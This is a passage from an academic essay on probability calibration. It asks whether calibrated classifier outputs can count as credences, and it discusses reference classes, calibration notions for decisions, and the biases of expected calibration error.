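If frequencies are needed, calibration does not single out one correct way of grouping. Van Fraassen proves that, however a forecaster sorts days into non-overlapping classes, she will be perfectly calibrated if she announces the true frequency of rain in each day's class. Dunn gives the example of two methods for diagnosing a broken finger. Of 100 patients with a swollen finger, 70 have a fracture. One method considers only the swelling and gives every patient a probability of 0.7. The other also considers pain. It gives 0.5 to the 50 patients with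 little pain, of whom 25 have a fracture, and 0.9 to the 50 with a lot of pain, of whom 45 do. Both methods are perfectly calibrated, although they disagree about every patient.

This is less of a problem for attribution than it looks. A person who uses the first method really is 70% sure, and a person who uses the second really is 90% sure when the patient is in severe pain. Calibration is a test of credences that people already have, and people with different credences can both be well calibrated. The choice of cases for the test still needs a justification.

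### Should everything reported define the group?

One answer is Gupta and Ramdas's rule that everything the recipient learns should define the group. They therefore call top-label calibration "philosophically more coherent" than confidence calibration.

The rule works well for a patient who wants to know how far to trust a diagnosis, but less well for finding out what a program believes. Suppose the clinic's software shows the patient "disease D, 60%" and the doctor all three probabilities. The rule then requires top-label calibration for the patient and full-distribution calibration for the doctor, although the program did a single computation. If the program has a credence, its calibration record should not depend on which output a person sees.

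It is also unclear how much of the patient's knowledge should define the group. Gupta and Ramdas use the report because the recipient knows it, but the patient also knows her age, symptoms and family history. If everything she knows defines the group, she may be the only person in it. The frequency of disease D in the group would then be 0 or 1, so no probability in between could match it.

A better reason to stop at the report is that the report is the claim being tested. The program tells many patients "disease D, 60%", and the natural way to check a claim made to many people is to look at all of them. This defence works for claims, so it justifies top-label calibration as a test of what a program announces. To extend it to credences, one would need to replace what the recipient was told with something about the program itself. (These objections are inferences. Gupta and Ramdas do not discuss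 credences, and their rule is not meant to identify them.)

### How philosophers group the cases

Van Fraassen, Dunn and Tang all look for such a replacement. They ask when a credence is reliable, justified or vindicated, rather than when a system has a credence. But to answer, they have to say which cases make up a credence's record.

Dunn's unit is the process that produces the credences. He collects all the propositions to which the process assigns a credence and sorts them by the number assigned. If n_j of the N propositions received the credence b_j, and a share r_j of them is true, the score is

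C = Σ_j (n_j / N) × (r_j − b_j)²

and 0 is perfect. The propositions within a group can be about anything, so for a classifier that counts as one process this is pooled calibration (the comparison is an inference). The actual cases are not enough, however. Dunn imagines a professor who lies to every odd-numbered student who visits him in a day and tells the truth to the even-numbered ones. Jane has always happened to be an even-numbered visitor. Her beliefs are all true but her method is unreliable, because she could easily have arrived one place earlier. Dunn therefore includes the credences that the process would have produced in similar circumstances.

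This addition also helps Dunn answer an objection from Alvin Goldman, which Dunn notes Teddy Seidenfeld also raised. If 70% of the propositions a person has opinions about happen to be true, she could be perfectly calibrated by giving them all a credence of 0.7. Dunn replies that the match would be a coincidence and would disappear in nearby circumstances. But he accepts that someone who considers every proposition along with its negation, and gives each a credence of 0.5, is perfectly reliable. He thinks she lacks informativeness, which is a separate virtue.

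Van Fraassen shows what goes wrong if only the number counts. A forecaster answers three questions on each of 100 days.

| Question | Probability given every day | Days on which the answer was yes |
|---|---|---|
| Will it rain? | 0.3 | 0 |
| Will it rain or snow? | 0.5 | 50 |
| Will it rain, snow or hail? | 0.3 | 60 |

The forecaster gave 0.3 to 200 propositions, and 60 of them (30%) were true. Half of the propositions given 0.5 were true as well, so the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. But the forecaster was badly wrong about rain, and gave "rain or snow" a higher probability than "rain, snow or hail", even though the first cannot be more likely than the second. Van Fraassen concludes that cases must be grouped by attribute, such as rain, as well as by the number. This is in effect classwise calibration, except that his attributes can overlap, unlike a classifier's classes.

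Van Fraassen then considers someone who assigns a probability of 1/6 to rain, to no rain, and to an ace on each of a thousand throws of a fair die. This person's total record will be quite good, but the throws are irrelevant to the two weather probabilities, which cannot both be right. Any cases added to the record should therefore resemble the original one. Ideally, the person would have had the same reference class in mind for all of them, but van Fraassen points out that this choice is hidden, often even from the person who makes it. He instead counts two things as alike if the person gives them the same probability for every attribute.

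In a classifier, two inputs are alike in this sense if they receive the same vector, so van Fraassen's likeness groups inputs as full-distribution calibration does. (He does not make this comparison, and he uses the groups to ask whether a set of judgments could be calibrated, not whether it is.) His reason is about the person who judges and does not mention a recipient. Inputs that receive the same probabilities throughout have probably been treated as the same kind of case, although two very different images can receive the same vector by accident. Gupta and Ramdas's rule lacks this sort of reason when it is applied to credences.

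Van Fraassen offers no general recipe for choosing reference classes and thinks it a mistake to demand one, because any recipe would itself need a justification. Tang says more about what fixes the class. On his account, a credence of x is justified if two conditions hold. First, it must be based on some ground, or evidence, and about a proportion x of the credences based on that ground must be true. Second, the person must not have a more inclusive ground that would give a different proportion. Someone who seems to see an elephant but ignores the memory of having taken a drug that causes elephant hallucinations fails the second condition.

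Tang's main example is Ida, who hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809 and gives this a credence of 0.9. The statement could be classed with everything Ida hears from any human being, or only with what this teacher says about Darwin in a low voice. Following William Alston, Tang chooses the class according to the psychological mechanism that produced the credence. If the mechanism responds to whatever the teacher says about Darwin, in any tone of voice, the class includes all of those statements but not remarks by Ida's father.

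Alston counts only cases in which the belief has the same content, whereas Tang also admits other propositions, provided that the same mechanism handles them. He does so because Darwin was born only once, so the proposition that he was born in 1809 is true in every case or in none, and a credence of 0.9 could never match the frequency with which it is true. A calibration test can hold disease D fixed because the disease recurs in many patients, but a test of a credence about who directed *Fight Club* has to draw on other questions.

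*What is justified credence?* (2017), a post on a mathematical philosophy blog, argues that Dunn's and Tang's accounts, properly understood, always give the same verdicts. If so, we can start from either the process or the ground. Either way, we need to know how the credence came about, and we cannot learn this from the output alone. If a network uses one mechanism to estimate how good its answer is, whatever the disease, then the mechanism's record covers all diseases, and confidence calibration is a fair test of it. If the network instead recognizes each disease by separate features, a good record on one disease is no evidence about another, and calibration should be tested separately for each. This application to networks is an inference, but it explains why no notion of calibration is right for every model.

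### One credence or a whole system?

Researchers usually attribute credences to language models one at a time. Keeling and Street describe a method in which a model answers the same question 100 times. If it names David Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, researchers infer a confidence of about 40% in the proposition that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. This attribution uses only one number from the distribution that the answers would supply.

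Dunn's account does not assume that a person's credences obey the probability axioms, or that someone with a credence in one proposition has credences in all the related ones. A doctor can be 60% sure of disease D without having decided how likely the alternatives are. On this view, a program that is right about D but divides the remaining 40% badly between E and F has made no mistake in its credence about D, and full-distribution calibration would test more than anyone has claimed. This is a good reason to be content with classwise or top-label calibration, but it does not justify using confidence calibration to test the credence in D, because confidence calibration does not keep the proposition fixed.

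Others hold that a credence can be assessed only as part of a system. The abstract of *The calibration question* (1984) treats calibration as a property of a person's entire body of opinion, and long-run frequencies as irrelevant to the probability of any particular event. Herrmann and Levinstein include coherence in their requirements for a belief-like representation, which also ties each credence to others. Van Fraassen's forecaster shows why this view is attractive, since the 0.3 for "rain, snow or hail" looks acceptable alone but not next to the 0.5.

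But requiring a system of opinions does not by itself favour full-distribution calibration. *The calibration question* defines calibration so that every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated. A program could meet this definition just by being coherent, however poorly its opinions about diseases matched the facts, so the definition drops the comparison with the world that made calibration interesting as evidence.

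A system can also be very small. Anyone who is 60% sure of disease D should be 40% sure that the patient does not have it, and "D" and "not D" already form a partition. With only two answers, full-distribution calibration requires nothing of D beyond the classwise test. The two views therefore disagree about how many other credences have to come with a credence in D. Someone who thinks that its negation is enough can accept the classwise test, while someone who thinks that it needs credences in E and F as well will want the larger partition. (This is an inference from the definitions.)

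A better argument for testing the whole vector applies even to a single credence. In the example with the six orderings, the classwise test averages over two sets of cases. The model gives class 2 a probability of 0.6 in both, but class 2 is more common in one than in the other. The method that always gave 0.7 for a swollen finger had a similar record, but it never registered how much pain the patient was in. This model does distinguish the two sets, since it gives them different probabilities for classes 1 and 3. It therefore has information that it doesn't use when it assigns 0.6 to class 2, and Tang's second condition is meant to detect this fault.

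That makes the credence poorly founded, but it does not show that the model has no credence in class 2. A doctor who records the patient's pain and then ignores it can still be 70% sure that the finger is broken.

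## Which notion must hold if the probabilities are to guide choices?

Credences are supposed to combine with preferences to produce choices. A doctor who knows how much each treatment helps or harms patients with each disease can use a program's probabilities to work out which treatment is best and how well her patients should do on average. If the probabilities are wrong, she may choose the wrong treatment, or her patients may do worse than she calculated.

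Probabilities can guide choices without being calibrated, but calibration can ensure that the choices turn out, on average, as well as the person making them expected. The kind of calibration needed depends on the choice.

Write U(a, k) for the payoff of action a when the true class is k. If the model's output is (v_1, ..., v_K), the predicted payoff of action a is

Σ_k v_k × U(a, k)

and a person who trusts the model takes the action with the highest predicted payoff. Now collect all the cases in which she takes action a. Let v̄_k be the average probability of class k in these cases, and r_k the share of them in which k is the true class. The average predicted payoff minus the average actual payoff is

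Σ_k (v̄_k − r_k) × U(a, k)

The prediction is right on average if the probabilities match the frequencies within each group of cases that lead to the same action. The payoffs determine how large these groups are and which classes' errors count.

### Answering or abstaining

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing, and "I don't know" earns s points, with s between 0 and 1. The predicted payoff of naming a class is its probability, so the best answer is the top-ranked class, with a predicted payoff equal to the confidence, m(X). The person answers if m(X) is above s and otherwise abstains.

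If the model is confidence calibrated, answering in the cases with confidence q earns q points on average, as predicted. Since this is true at every confidence level above s, and abstaining always earns s, the predicted average score over all cases is correct. Conversely, if that prediction is correct for every value of s, the model must be confidence calibrated, because comparing two nearby values of s isolates the cases with confidence between them. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) prove this equivalence in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, but point out that such tasks are only a tiny part of what people use predictions for.

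Confidence calibration is no longer enough if some answers matter more than others. In Gupta and Ramdas's example, a program names disease 1 for half of the patients and disease 2 for the other half, always with confidence 0.6, and is right 20% and 100% of the time respectively. Suppose that a clinic can only accept or reject the program's answer, and that accepting a right answer is worth 3 points for disease 1 and 1 point for disease 2. The predicted average for accepting every answer is 0.5 × 0.6 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.2 points. The actual average is 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 1.0 × 1 = 0.8. Top-label calibration would prevent this error. (The payoffs are an addition to their example.)

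Even when a forecast correctly predicts the payoff of a choice, another choice may be better. Resin and colleagues give a forecast that ranks the wrong class first. Someone who always names class 1 is right 40% of the time, as predicted, but would be right 50% of the time by naming class 2.

### Betting on one class

A ticket on class k pays 1 if k is the true class and nothing otherwise. At a price of c, the predicted gain is f_k(X) − c, so a person who trusts the model buys the ticket whenever f_k(X) is above c. If the model is classwise calibrated, the average gain when class k gets probability q is q − c, as predicted, at any price. The average gain also matches the prediction for any other choice whose payoffs depend only on whether k is true, such as whether to treat a patient for disease E. Zhao and colleagues prove an equivalence for classwise calibration too, for tasks in which a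 person says that a given class is true or false, or declines to say.

Top-label calibration does not protect someone who bets on a lower-ranked class. Take the model that always gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) while the actual frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). At a price of 0.20, a ticket that pays 1 if class 2 occurs has a predicted gain of 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Class 2 occurs in only 10% of cases, so the buyer loses 0.10 per ticket on average. She would also refuse a ticket on class 3 at the same price, although she would gain 0.10 on average from it. Someone who uses the model only to answer or abstain would never notice the problem.

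### Choices that depend on several classes

Many choices depend on more than one probability. For example, a doctor who can give only one of two drugs has to compare the probabilities of the diseases the drugs treat.

The model whose outputs are the six orderings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 shows how classwise calibration can fail here. Suppose a person holds a ticket on class 1 and can pay 0.10 to exchange it for a ticket on class 2. The predicted gain is f_2(X) − f_1(X) − 0.10, which is positive for three of the six outputs.

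| Output | Actual frequencies | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | (0.0, 0.7, 0.3) | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Average | | 0.233 | 0.167 |

The person expects to gain 0.233 per swap but gains only 0.167. Under classwise calibration, the errors for each probability cancel across two outputs here, but the person may swap on only one of them. For example, class 1 gets a probability of 0.3 in the second row of the table and in the output (0.3, 0.1, 0.6). It is more common than predicted in the second row and less common than predicted in the other output. The person swaps only in the second row, so she gives up class 1 tickets when they are worth more than the model predicts. The 0.3 for class 2 in the third row causes a similar loss.

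Full-distribution calibration rules this out, whatever the payoffs are. All cases with the same predicted distribution lead to the same action, so cases whose errors cancel each other out can't receive different actions.

Other choices depend on a sum of probabilities. In *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) give the example of a classifier whose probabilities for "cat" and for "dog" are each calibrated. Someone who wants to know whether a picture shows an animal would naturally add the two, but the sum can be far from calibrated. This can happen only with four or more classes, because with three, the probabilities of any two sum to one minus the probability of the third.

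### Decision calibration

Zhao and colleagues turn the match between predicted and actual payoffs into a definition. Choose a set of payoff functions, and let δ be any rule for choosing actions from the model's output that is optimal for some payoff function in the set. The model is decision calibrated for the set if

E[U(δ(f(X)), Ŷ)] = E[U(δ(f(X)), Y)]

for every such rule and every payoff function U in the set with the same actions. Ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn from the model's own probabilities, and Y is the real one. The left side is the predicted payoff, which a hospital can compute before it knows what happened to its patients. (The paper uses losses instead of payoffs, which changes only the sign.)

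If a model meets this definition, someone who acts on its probabilities knows her average payoff in advance, and she would not have done better with a rule suited to another payoff function in the set. Decision calibration is the same as confidence calibration if the set contains only answer-or-abstain tasks, classwise calibration if it contains only the one-class tasks, and full-distribution calibration if it contains all payoff functions.

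Both guarantees are about averages over the whole population, so they do not cover a particular patient. They also assume that the person uses only the model's output, so they do not apply to a doctor who combines it with what she sees in the examination room.

Zhao and colleagues think that full-distribution calibration is often more than people need, because most people choose among a few options. They therefore study decision calibration for all payoff functions with K actions. If a model has this calibration, then for any one such function we could replace all the outputs that lead to the same action with their average. The new model would have at most K different outputs, recommend the same actions and have full-distribution calibration. The number of cases needed to check decision calibration up to a small error grows only polynomially with the number of actions and classes. Gopalan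 and colleagues reply that the computation is probably intractable even with enough cases, because it is as hard as a learning problem that likely has no efficient solution.

Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of skin lesions in seven categories. A neural network with an accuracy of about 90% supplied the probabilities, and an imaginary hospital used them to decide whether to treat. The hospital's actual losses were generally much greater than predicted. After the researchers recalibrated the network for decisions, the two almost matched. The method also reduced the difference for 500 randomly generated loss functions. It helped on ImageNet, a set of everyday pictures, too, but less with 1,000 classes than with ten. Random loss functions cover many possible choices but provide little evidence about which ones hospitals face.

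### Is trusting the forecast better than ignoring it?

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) proposes a weaker requirement. It compares a person who trusts each forecast with one who ignores the forecasts and always acts on the overall frequencies of the classes. The U-calibration error is the largest amount by which the second person's payoff can exceed the first's, over all payoff functions with values between −1 and 1. If the error is zero, trusting the forecasts is never worse than acting on the overall frequencies.

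A good accuracy score does not guarantee that probabilities will guide choices well. In one of their examples, an event occurs half of the time, and a forecaster who always gives it a probability of 0 or 1 is right in 80% of cases. The forecaster's average squared error is 0.2, better than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 0.5. But suppose a bet on the event wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, while a bet against it wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. Always betting on the event gains 0.4 per round on average, while following the forecaster gains only 0.3.

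Full-distribution calibration guarantees a U-calibration error of zero. Classwise calibration does not, as Kleinberg and colleagues prove with a forecaster that gives six different outputs for three classes.

| Output | Share of rounds | True class |
|---|---|---|
| (2/3, 0, 1/3) | 2/9 | 1 |
| (1/3, 0, 2/3) | 1/9 | 1 |
| (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 2/9 | 2 |
| (2/3, 1/3, 0) | 1/9 | 2 |
| (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 2/9 | 3 |
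| (0, 2/3, 1/3) | 1/9 | 3 |

Each class is true in two thirds of the rounds where it gets 2/3, in one third of those where it gets 1/3, and never when it gets 0. The person can choose action H, which pays 3, 6 or 5 depending on whether the true class is 1, 2 or 3, or action L, which pays 5, 3 or 0. If she knows only that the classes are equally common, she always chooses H and earns an average of 14/3, or about 4.67, per round. Trusting the forecasts makes her switch to L when the output is (2/3, 1/3, 0). Class 2 is always true in those rounds, so she gets 3 instead of 6, and her average falls to about 4.33, compared with a predicted average of about 4.70. She would therefore be better off without the model, whereas the classwise calibrated model in the ticket example was still useful, though less useful than predicted.

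A U-calibration error of zero does not imply calibration. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a forecaster who gives 1/4 on half of the days, when the event never happens, and 3/4 on the other half, when it always does. Acting on these forecasts is never worse than acting on a constant 1/2, yet each forecast is off by 1/4 from the true frequency. A ticket bought at 0.50 on a "3/4" day has a predicted gain of 0.25 and an actual gain of 0.50. Zero U-calibration error therefore means that the probabilities are safe to use, but not that the person will get the gain she expects.

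### What miscalibration costs

Hu and Wu measure how much better a person would do if someone corrected the forecasts. They replace each forecast with the frequency of the event on the occasions when the forecaster gave that forecast, and calculate how much the person's average payoff improves. The calibration decision loss is the largest such improvement across all payoff functions with values between 0 and 1.

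In their example, the forecast gives a 40% chance of rain on half of the days and a 60% chance on the other half, but it rains on 20% of the days in the first group and 80% in the second. The average gap between probability and frequency is 0.2. A person takes an umbrella if the forecast chance of rain is at least 50%, and gets 1 point if she has it on a rainy day or leaves it at home on a dry one. Correcting the forecasts to 20% and 80% would not change what she does on any day, so the miscalibration does not lower her score.

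It does affect what she expects, because the forecast implies a 60% chance each day that she makes the right choice, but she makes it 80% of the time. The forecasts lead her to the best actions but predict the wrong payoff, so they have no decision loss but fail the equation for decision calibration. Hu and Wu do not make this comparison. For this task, the forecasts are adequate if a credence only has to recommend good actions, but not if it must also give an accurate probability of success.

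The error would lead to losses in other choices. If a ticket on rain were priced at 0.30, the person would buy it on "40%" days and lose 0.10 each time on average. In general, if g is the average gap, the calibration decision loss is between g² and 2g. Here g is 0.2, so the loss is between 0.04 and 0.4.

The loss is zero only if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. To see why, imagine a person whose action is to name a number a, and who gets 1 − (a − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. She names the forecast, and the correction would improve her average payoff by the average squared gap, so any gap costs her something. Hu and Wu's main results are for yes/no forecasts. The same argument works for whole vectors, with the squared distance between the vector of probabilities and the vector of frequencies, so for more classes a decision loss of zero requires full-distribution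 calibration. (This extension is an inference.)

Kleinberg and colleagues doubt that everyone needs calibration. They think it matters most when a strategic opponent controls the outcome, because the opponent could exploit a person who merely does no worse than they would by acting on the overall frequencies. For outcomes like the weather, they see no obvious advantage of calibration over U-calibration. Their point about payoffs is fair, but it does not help someone who wants to read 3/4 as the degree of belief that the event's frequency supports.

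### Testable and actionable measures

To use one of these measures, we have to estimate it from a limited number of cases. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) call a measure actionable if a small error guarantees good decisions, and testable if a finite sample can show whether the error is small.

Calibration decision loss is actionable but not testable. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) show why, using the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts can be any number between 1/3 and 2/3. In a sample, no two forecasts are the same, so each has a single outcome and its "actual frequency" is 0 or 1. Replacing the forecasts with these frequencies looks like a great improvement, so the loss computed from the sample is at least 1/9 however large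 the sample is, although the true loss is zero.

Rossellini and colleagues' solution is cutoff calibration error, which covers only corrections that keep the forecasts in order. Bairaktari and colleagues object that this weakens the guarantee and that the choice of corrections is arbitrary. They prefer to change how people use the forecasts. If a person rounds each forecast before acting on it, many cases share the same value, and the person can estimate from their outcomes how often the event happens among them. The resulting measure limits how much payoff a person can lose through miscalibration, for every bounded payoff function, provided that the person rounds in the right way.

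*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (September 2026) also claims both properties for its measure, rankECE. But calibration decision loss and cutoff calibration error come from work on yes/no forecasts, as *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) notes. They are therefore less useful for testing a credence function over many answers.

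### Does the required notion depend on the available choices?

One could object that a credence needs to guide only the choices a system faces. If a quiz program can only answer or abstain, and all its errors cost the same, confidence calibration is enough to make its predicted payoffs correct. An interpretationist, who attributes credences to make sense of behaviour, might see no reason to require a stronger notion. The notion of calibration needed to attribute credences would then depend on which actions the system can take.

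If a correct prediction were a condition for having credences, changing the fee for swapping tickets could give the model credences or take them away, even though its outputs stay the same. When the fee is 0.10, the predicted gain of 0.233 is wrong. When it is 0.25, only the first two swaps in the table are worth making. Their predicted gains are 0.25 and 0.05 and their actual gains are 0.45 and −0.15, so both pairs average 0.15 and the prediction is right. We also expect a credence to work with different preferences. A person who is 60% sure of rain can use that credence to decide about an umbrella today and a picnic tomorrow.

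We could instead include all the choices a system might face but limit the number of options, as Zhao and colleagues do. But if the payoffs can be anything, two options are enough to require full-distribution calibration. In the six-row model, the difference between the probabilities of classes 2 and 1 is different for every output, so we can separate the outputs by changing the fee. At a fee of 0.40, the only swap worth making is at (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), where the predicted gain is 0.10 and the actual gain is 0.30. Other payoffs reveal errors in other classes. The same method works for any model with a finite number of outputs, so such a model can predict the payoff correctly in every two-option choice only if it has full-distribution calibration. We infer this from the definitions, and Zhao and colleagues do not state it. The number of options matters when we allow small errors, because with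 few options there are few groups of cases, and the errors of many rare outputs can cancel within each group.

The proposition that a credence is about sets a more principled limit on which choices the credence should guide. A credence that a patient has disease E should guide choices whose payoffs depend only on whether the patient has E, whatever the stakes and however many options there are. The best option then depends only on the probability of E, so classwise calibration is enough. A credence function should guide choices with any payoffs, so it needs full-distribution calibration. Considering payoffs therefore leads to the same notions as comparing records did, and these notions do not change with the system's circumstances.

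The available actions still affect what we can learn from behaviour. Two quiz programs that give the same top answers with the same confidence would answer and abstain in the same cases, even if they divided the remaining probability differently. An interpretationist who knows only these choices has no grounds for attributing a credence in the second-ranked answer to either program, even if the probabilities for that answer are well calibrated.

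## What does expected calibration error compute, and how biased is it?

Most papers that report a model's calibration give its expected calibration error (ECE). ECE estimates the true calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and actual frequency in the whole population. Researchers can't measure that gap directly on a test set, because most networks give almost every input a slightly different probability, which leaves only one outcome to compare with each probability. ECE therefore groups answers with similar confidences. This grouping creates its two main biases, one that makes the estimate too high and one that makes it too low.

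### The formula

To compute ECE, we record the confidence of the model's top answer to each question and whether that answer was right. We then divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins and sort the answers into them by confidence. For each bin b, conf_b is the average confidence, acc_b is the share of right answers, and n_b is the number of answers. With n answers in total,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc_b − conf_b|

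Suppose a model answers 100 questions and we use five bins, of which the lowest two stay empty.

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.014 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.033 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.072, so confidence and accuracy differ by about seven percentage points on average. Some papers square the gaps before averaging them and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. That version comes to 0.077 here.

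Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, trace the name "expected calibration error" (ECE) to a 2015 paper by Naeini and colleagues. They cite that paper and a 2017 study by Guo and colleagues for the most popular version, which uses 15 bins of equal width. They prefer to read the "E" as "estimated", since the formula is not a mathematical expectation. Several theoretical papers instead use "ECE" for the true calibration error, so a theorem about "ECE" is not always about the estimate that other papers report.

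The usual version estimates only confidence calibration. Its inputs are the confidence and whether the answer was right, so it misses errors like those in Gupta and Ramdas's example of the two diseases. We can use the same formula for classwise calibration if we replace the confidence with the probability of one class, and whether the answer was right with whether that class was the true one. Calibration of whole probability vectors is much harder to estimate because we would need bins in many dimensions.

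### Errors that cancel within a bin

Suppose a bin runs from 0.8 to 0.9. Half of its answers have a confidence of 0.81 and are right 91% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.89 and are right 79% of the time. The average confidence and the share of right answers are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE. But every confidence in the bin is off by 0.10, so its true calibration error is 0.10.

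Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured error but never raise it, because overestimates and underestimates in the same bin cancel. Confidence calibration is weaker than top-label calibration for the same reason. They also show that, for any choice of bins and any model whose output varies continuously and never repeats, there is a population in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. In such a population, the model's output is far too low for half of the cases in each bin and far too high for the other half.

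Kumar and colleagues tested this on a real model, VGG16, an image classifier that labeled about 64.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly. They used 20,000 pictures to recalibrate it, 5,000 to set bin boundaries that divided the pictures equally, and 25,000 to measure the error. With 15 bins, the measured error was about 0.02. It rose as they added bins, and they conclude that the true error is at least twice the 15-bin estimate. They measured the squared version, but found the same pattern for the average absolute gap and on CIFAR-10.

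### Noise that looks like miscalibration

Even a perfectly calibrated model almost never matches its confidence exactly in a sample. If a bin contains n answers with a confidence of p, and each is right with probability p, the share of right answers varies around p with a standard deviation of sqrt(p(1 − p)/n). ECE takes the absolute value of the gap, so deviations above and below p both count as error. The average absolute deviation of a normal distribution is its standard deviation multiplied by sqrt(2/π), so the expected gap is about

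sqrt(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

For p = 0.7, this is 0.037 with 100 answers and 0.08 with 20. (This is a textbook approximation applied to a single bin, and it does not come from the papers on ECE.)

The same formula roughly estimates the noise in a whole test. Suppose all the confidences are close to 0.7 and 1,000 answers fall evenly into 15 bins, about 67 per bin. A perfectly calibrated model would then have an expected ECE of about 0.045, or 0.014 with 10,000 answers. The noise is smaller when confidences are close to 1, because p(1 − p) is smaller there. At 0.95, the expected ECE for 1,000 answers is about 0.02.

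Noise inflates the estimate much less when the model is miscalibrated. If answers with a confidence of 0.7 are right 60% of the time, the observed gap in a bin of 100 is sometimes above 0.10 and sometimes below, and these deviations almost cancel, so the expected gap is about 0.101. The upward bias of ECE is therefore largest when a model is well calibrated, which is when researchers are most likely to cite ECE as evidence that the model has credences.

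Adding bins increases the noise, since each bin then has fewer answers. This complicates the result for VGG16, because a rise in the estimate does not show that errors were cancelling unless one has subtracted the noise. In the squared version, noise adds about B × p(1 − p)/n to the squared error, where B is the number of bins. If p(1 − p) averages 0.15 and the error without noise is 0.02 at both bin counts, an uncorrected estimate from 25,000 pictures would be about 0.022 with 15 bins and 0.032 with 100.

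Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, analyse both biases for yes/no forecasts. On average, ECE is at least as large as the error that remains after binning, which is at most as large as the true error. ECE can therefore overestimate or underestimate the true error. They also derive upper bounds on the size of the total bias, assuming that the frequency of the event changes smoothly with the forecast. The best number of bins then grows with the cube root of the number of cases, so with eight times as many cases, the best number of bins doubles and the bound on the bias halves.

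These limits are loose, however. With 1,000 cases, 15 equal-width bins and a frequency that changes no faster than the forecast, they guarantee only that the bias averages at most 0.28, which is several times larger than most errors people want to measure. We can use the analysis to choose the number of bins as a test grows, but not to work out how far off a particular ECE is.

### How large is the bias in practice?

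Roelofs and colleagues measured the bias by simulating models whose true calibration error they could calculate. They started from ten published sets of outputs from four kinds of neural network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each set, they fitted one curve to the distribution of confidences and another to the accuracy at each confidence, which together determine the true error. They then drew 1,000 artificial test sets from the curves, estimated the error of each, and subtracted the true error from the average estimate. They used the squared version of calibration error throughout.

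The bias increased as the true error decreased, as expected from the argument about noise. In one simulation, a model was perfectly calibrated and had confidences like those of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Its ECE, computed with 15 equal-width bins, was systematically large across a million samples of 200 answers each.

The bias also affected which recalibration method looked best. Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of the ten sets of outputs, and the method with the lowest usual ECE was also the best according to their fitted curves in only three cases. They suggest that the bias may have affected Guo and colleagues' conclusions. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) cites two earlier studies in which changing only the number of bins could change which of two models seemed better calibrated.

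In a separate simulation with evenly spread confidences, Roelofs and colleagues checked how often a test that wrongly flags 5% of calibrated models would detect miscalibration. Detecting an error of 0.02 took more than 10,000 cases. With fewer than 500 cases, the test could reliably detect only errors above 0.10. A good result on a few hundred questions is weak evidence that a model is calibrated, because a model that is off by five or eight percentage points could easily get the same result.

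### Better bins

The simplest fix is to use equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of answers, instead of equal-width bins. Image classifiers are often very confident, as ResNet-50 was in Gupta and Ramdas's test. With equal-width bins, most of their answers then fall into one bin, which hides the differences among them. The other bins hold so few answers that their gaps are largely noise. Equal-mass bins had a smaller bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator that Roelofs and colleagues tried, on all three image datasets. The advantage was smallest on ImageNet, where confidences are less concentrated.

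Roelofs and colleagues also propose ECE-sweep, a method for choosing the number of bins. It starts with a few equal-mass bins and adds more as long as the share of right answers never falls from one bin to the next. They argue that a well-trained model should be right more often when it is more confident, so a fall is probably noise caused by bins that are too small. ECE-sweep matched the fitted curves on the best recalibration method in seven cases out of ten, compared with three for the usual ECE.

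All the accuracy curves in their simulations rose with confidence, though, so the simulations could not show what happens when this assumption is false. The bin with confidences of 0.81 and 0.89 is such a case. If we split it in two, accuracy falls from 0.91 to 0.79, so ECE-sweep would return to a single bin and report an error of 0, however many answers we collected. (This is an inference from how the method works.)

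### Subtracting the noise

Meteorologists found another repair, which Kumar and colleagues brought to machine learning. It corrects the squared gap in each bin by an estimate of what noise adds:

(acc_b − conf_b)² − acc_b(1 − acc_b) / (n_b − 1)

If a bin has a confidence of 0.7 and 60% of its answers were right, the squared gap is 0.01. With 20 answers, the correction is 0.24 / 19 = 0.0126, and subtracting it gives a slightly negative result, so the gap is no larger than noise would produce. With 100 answers, the correction is 0.0024 and the result is 0.0076, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.087.

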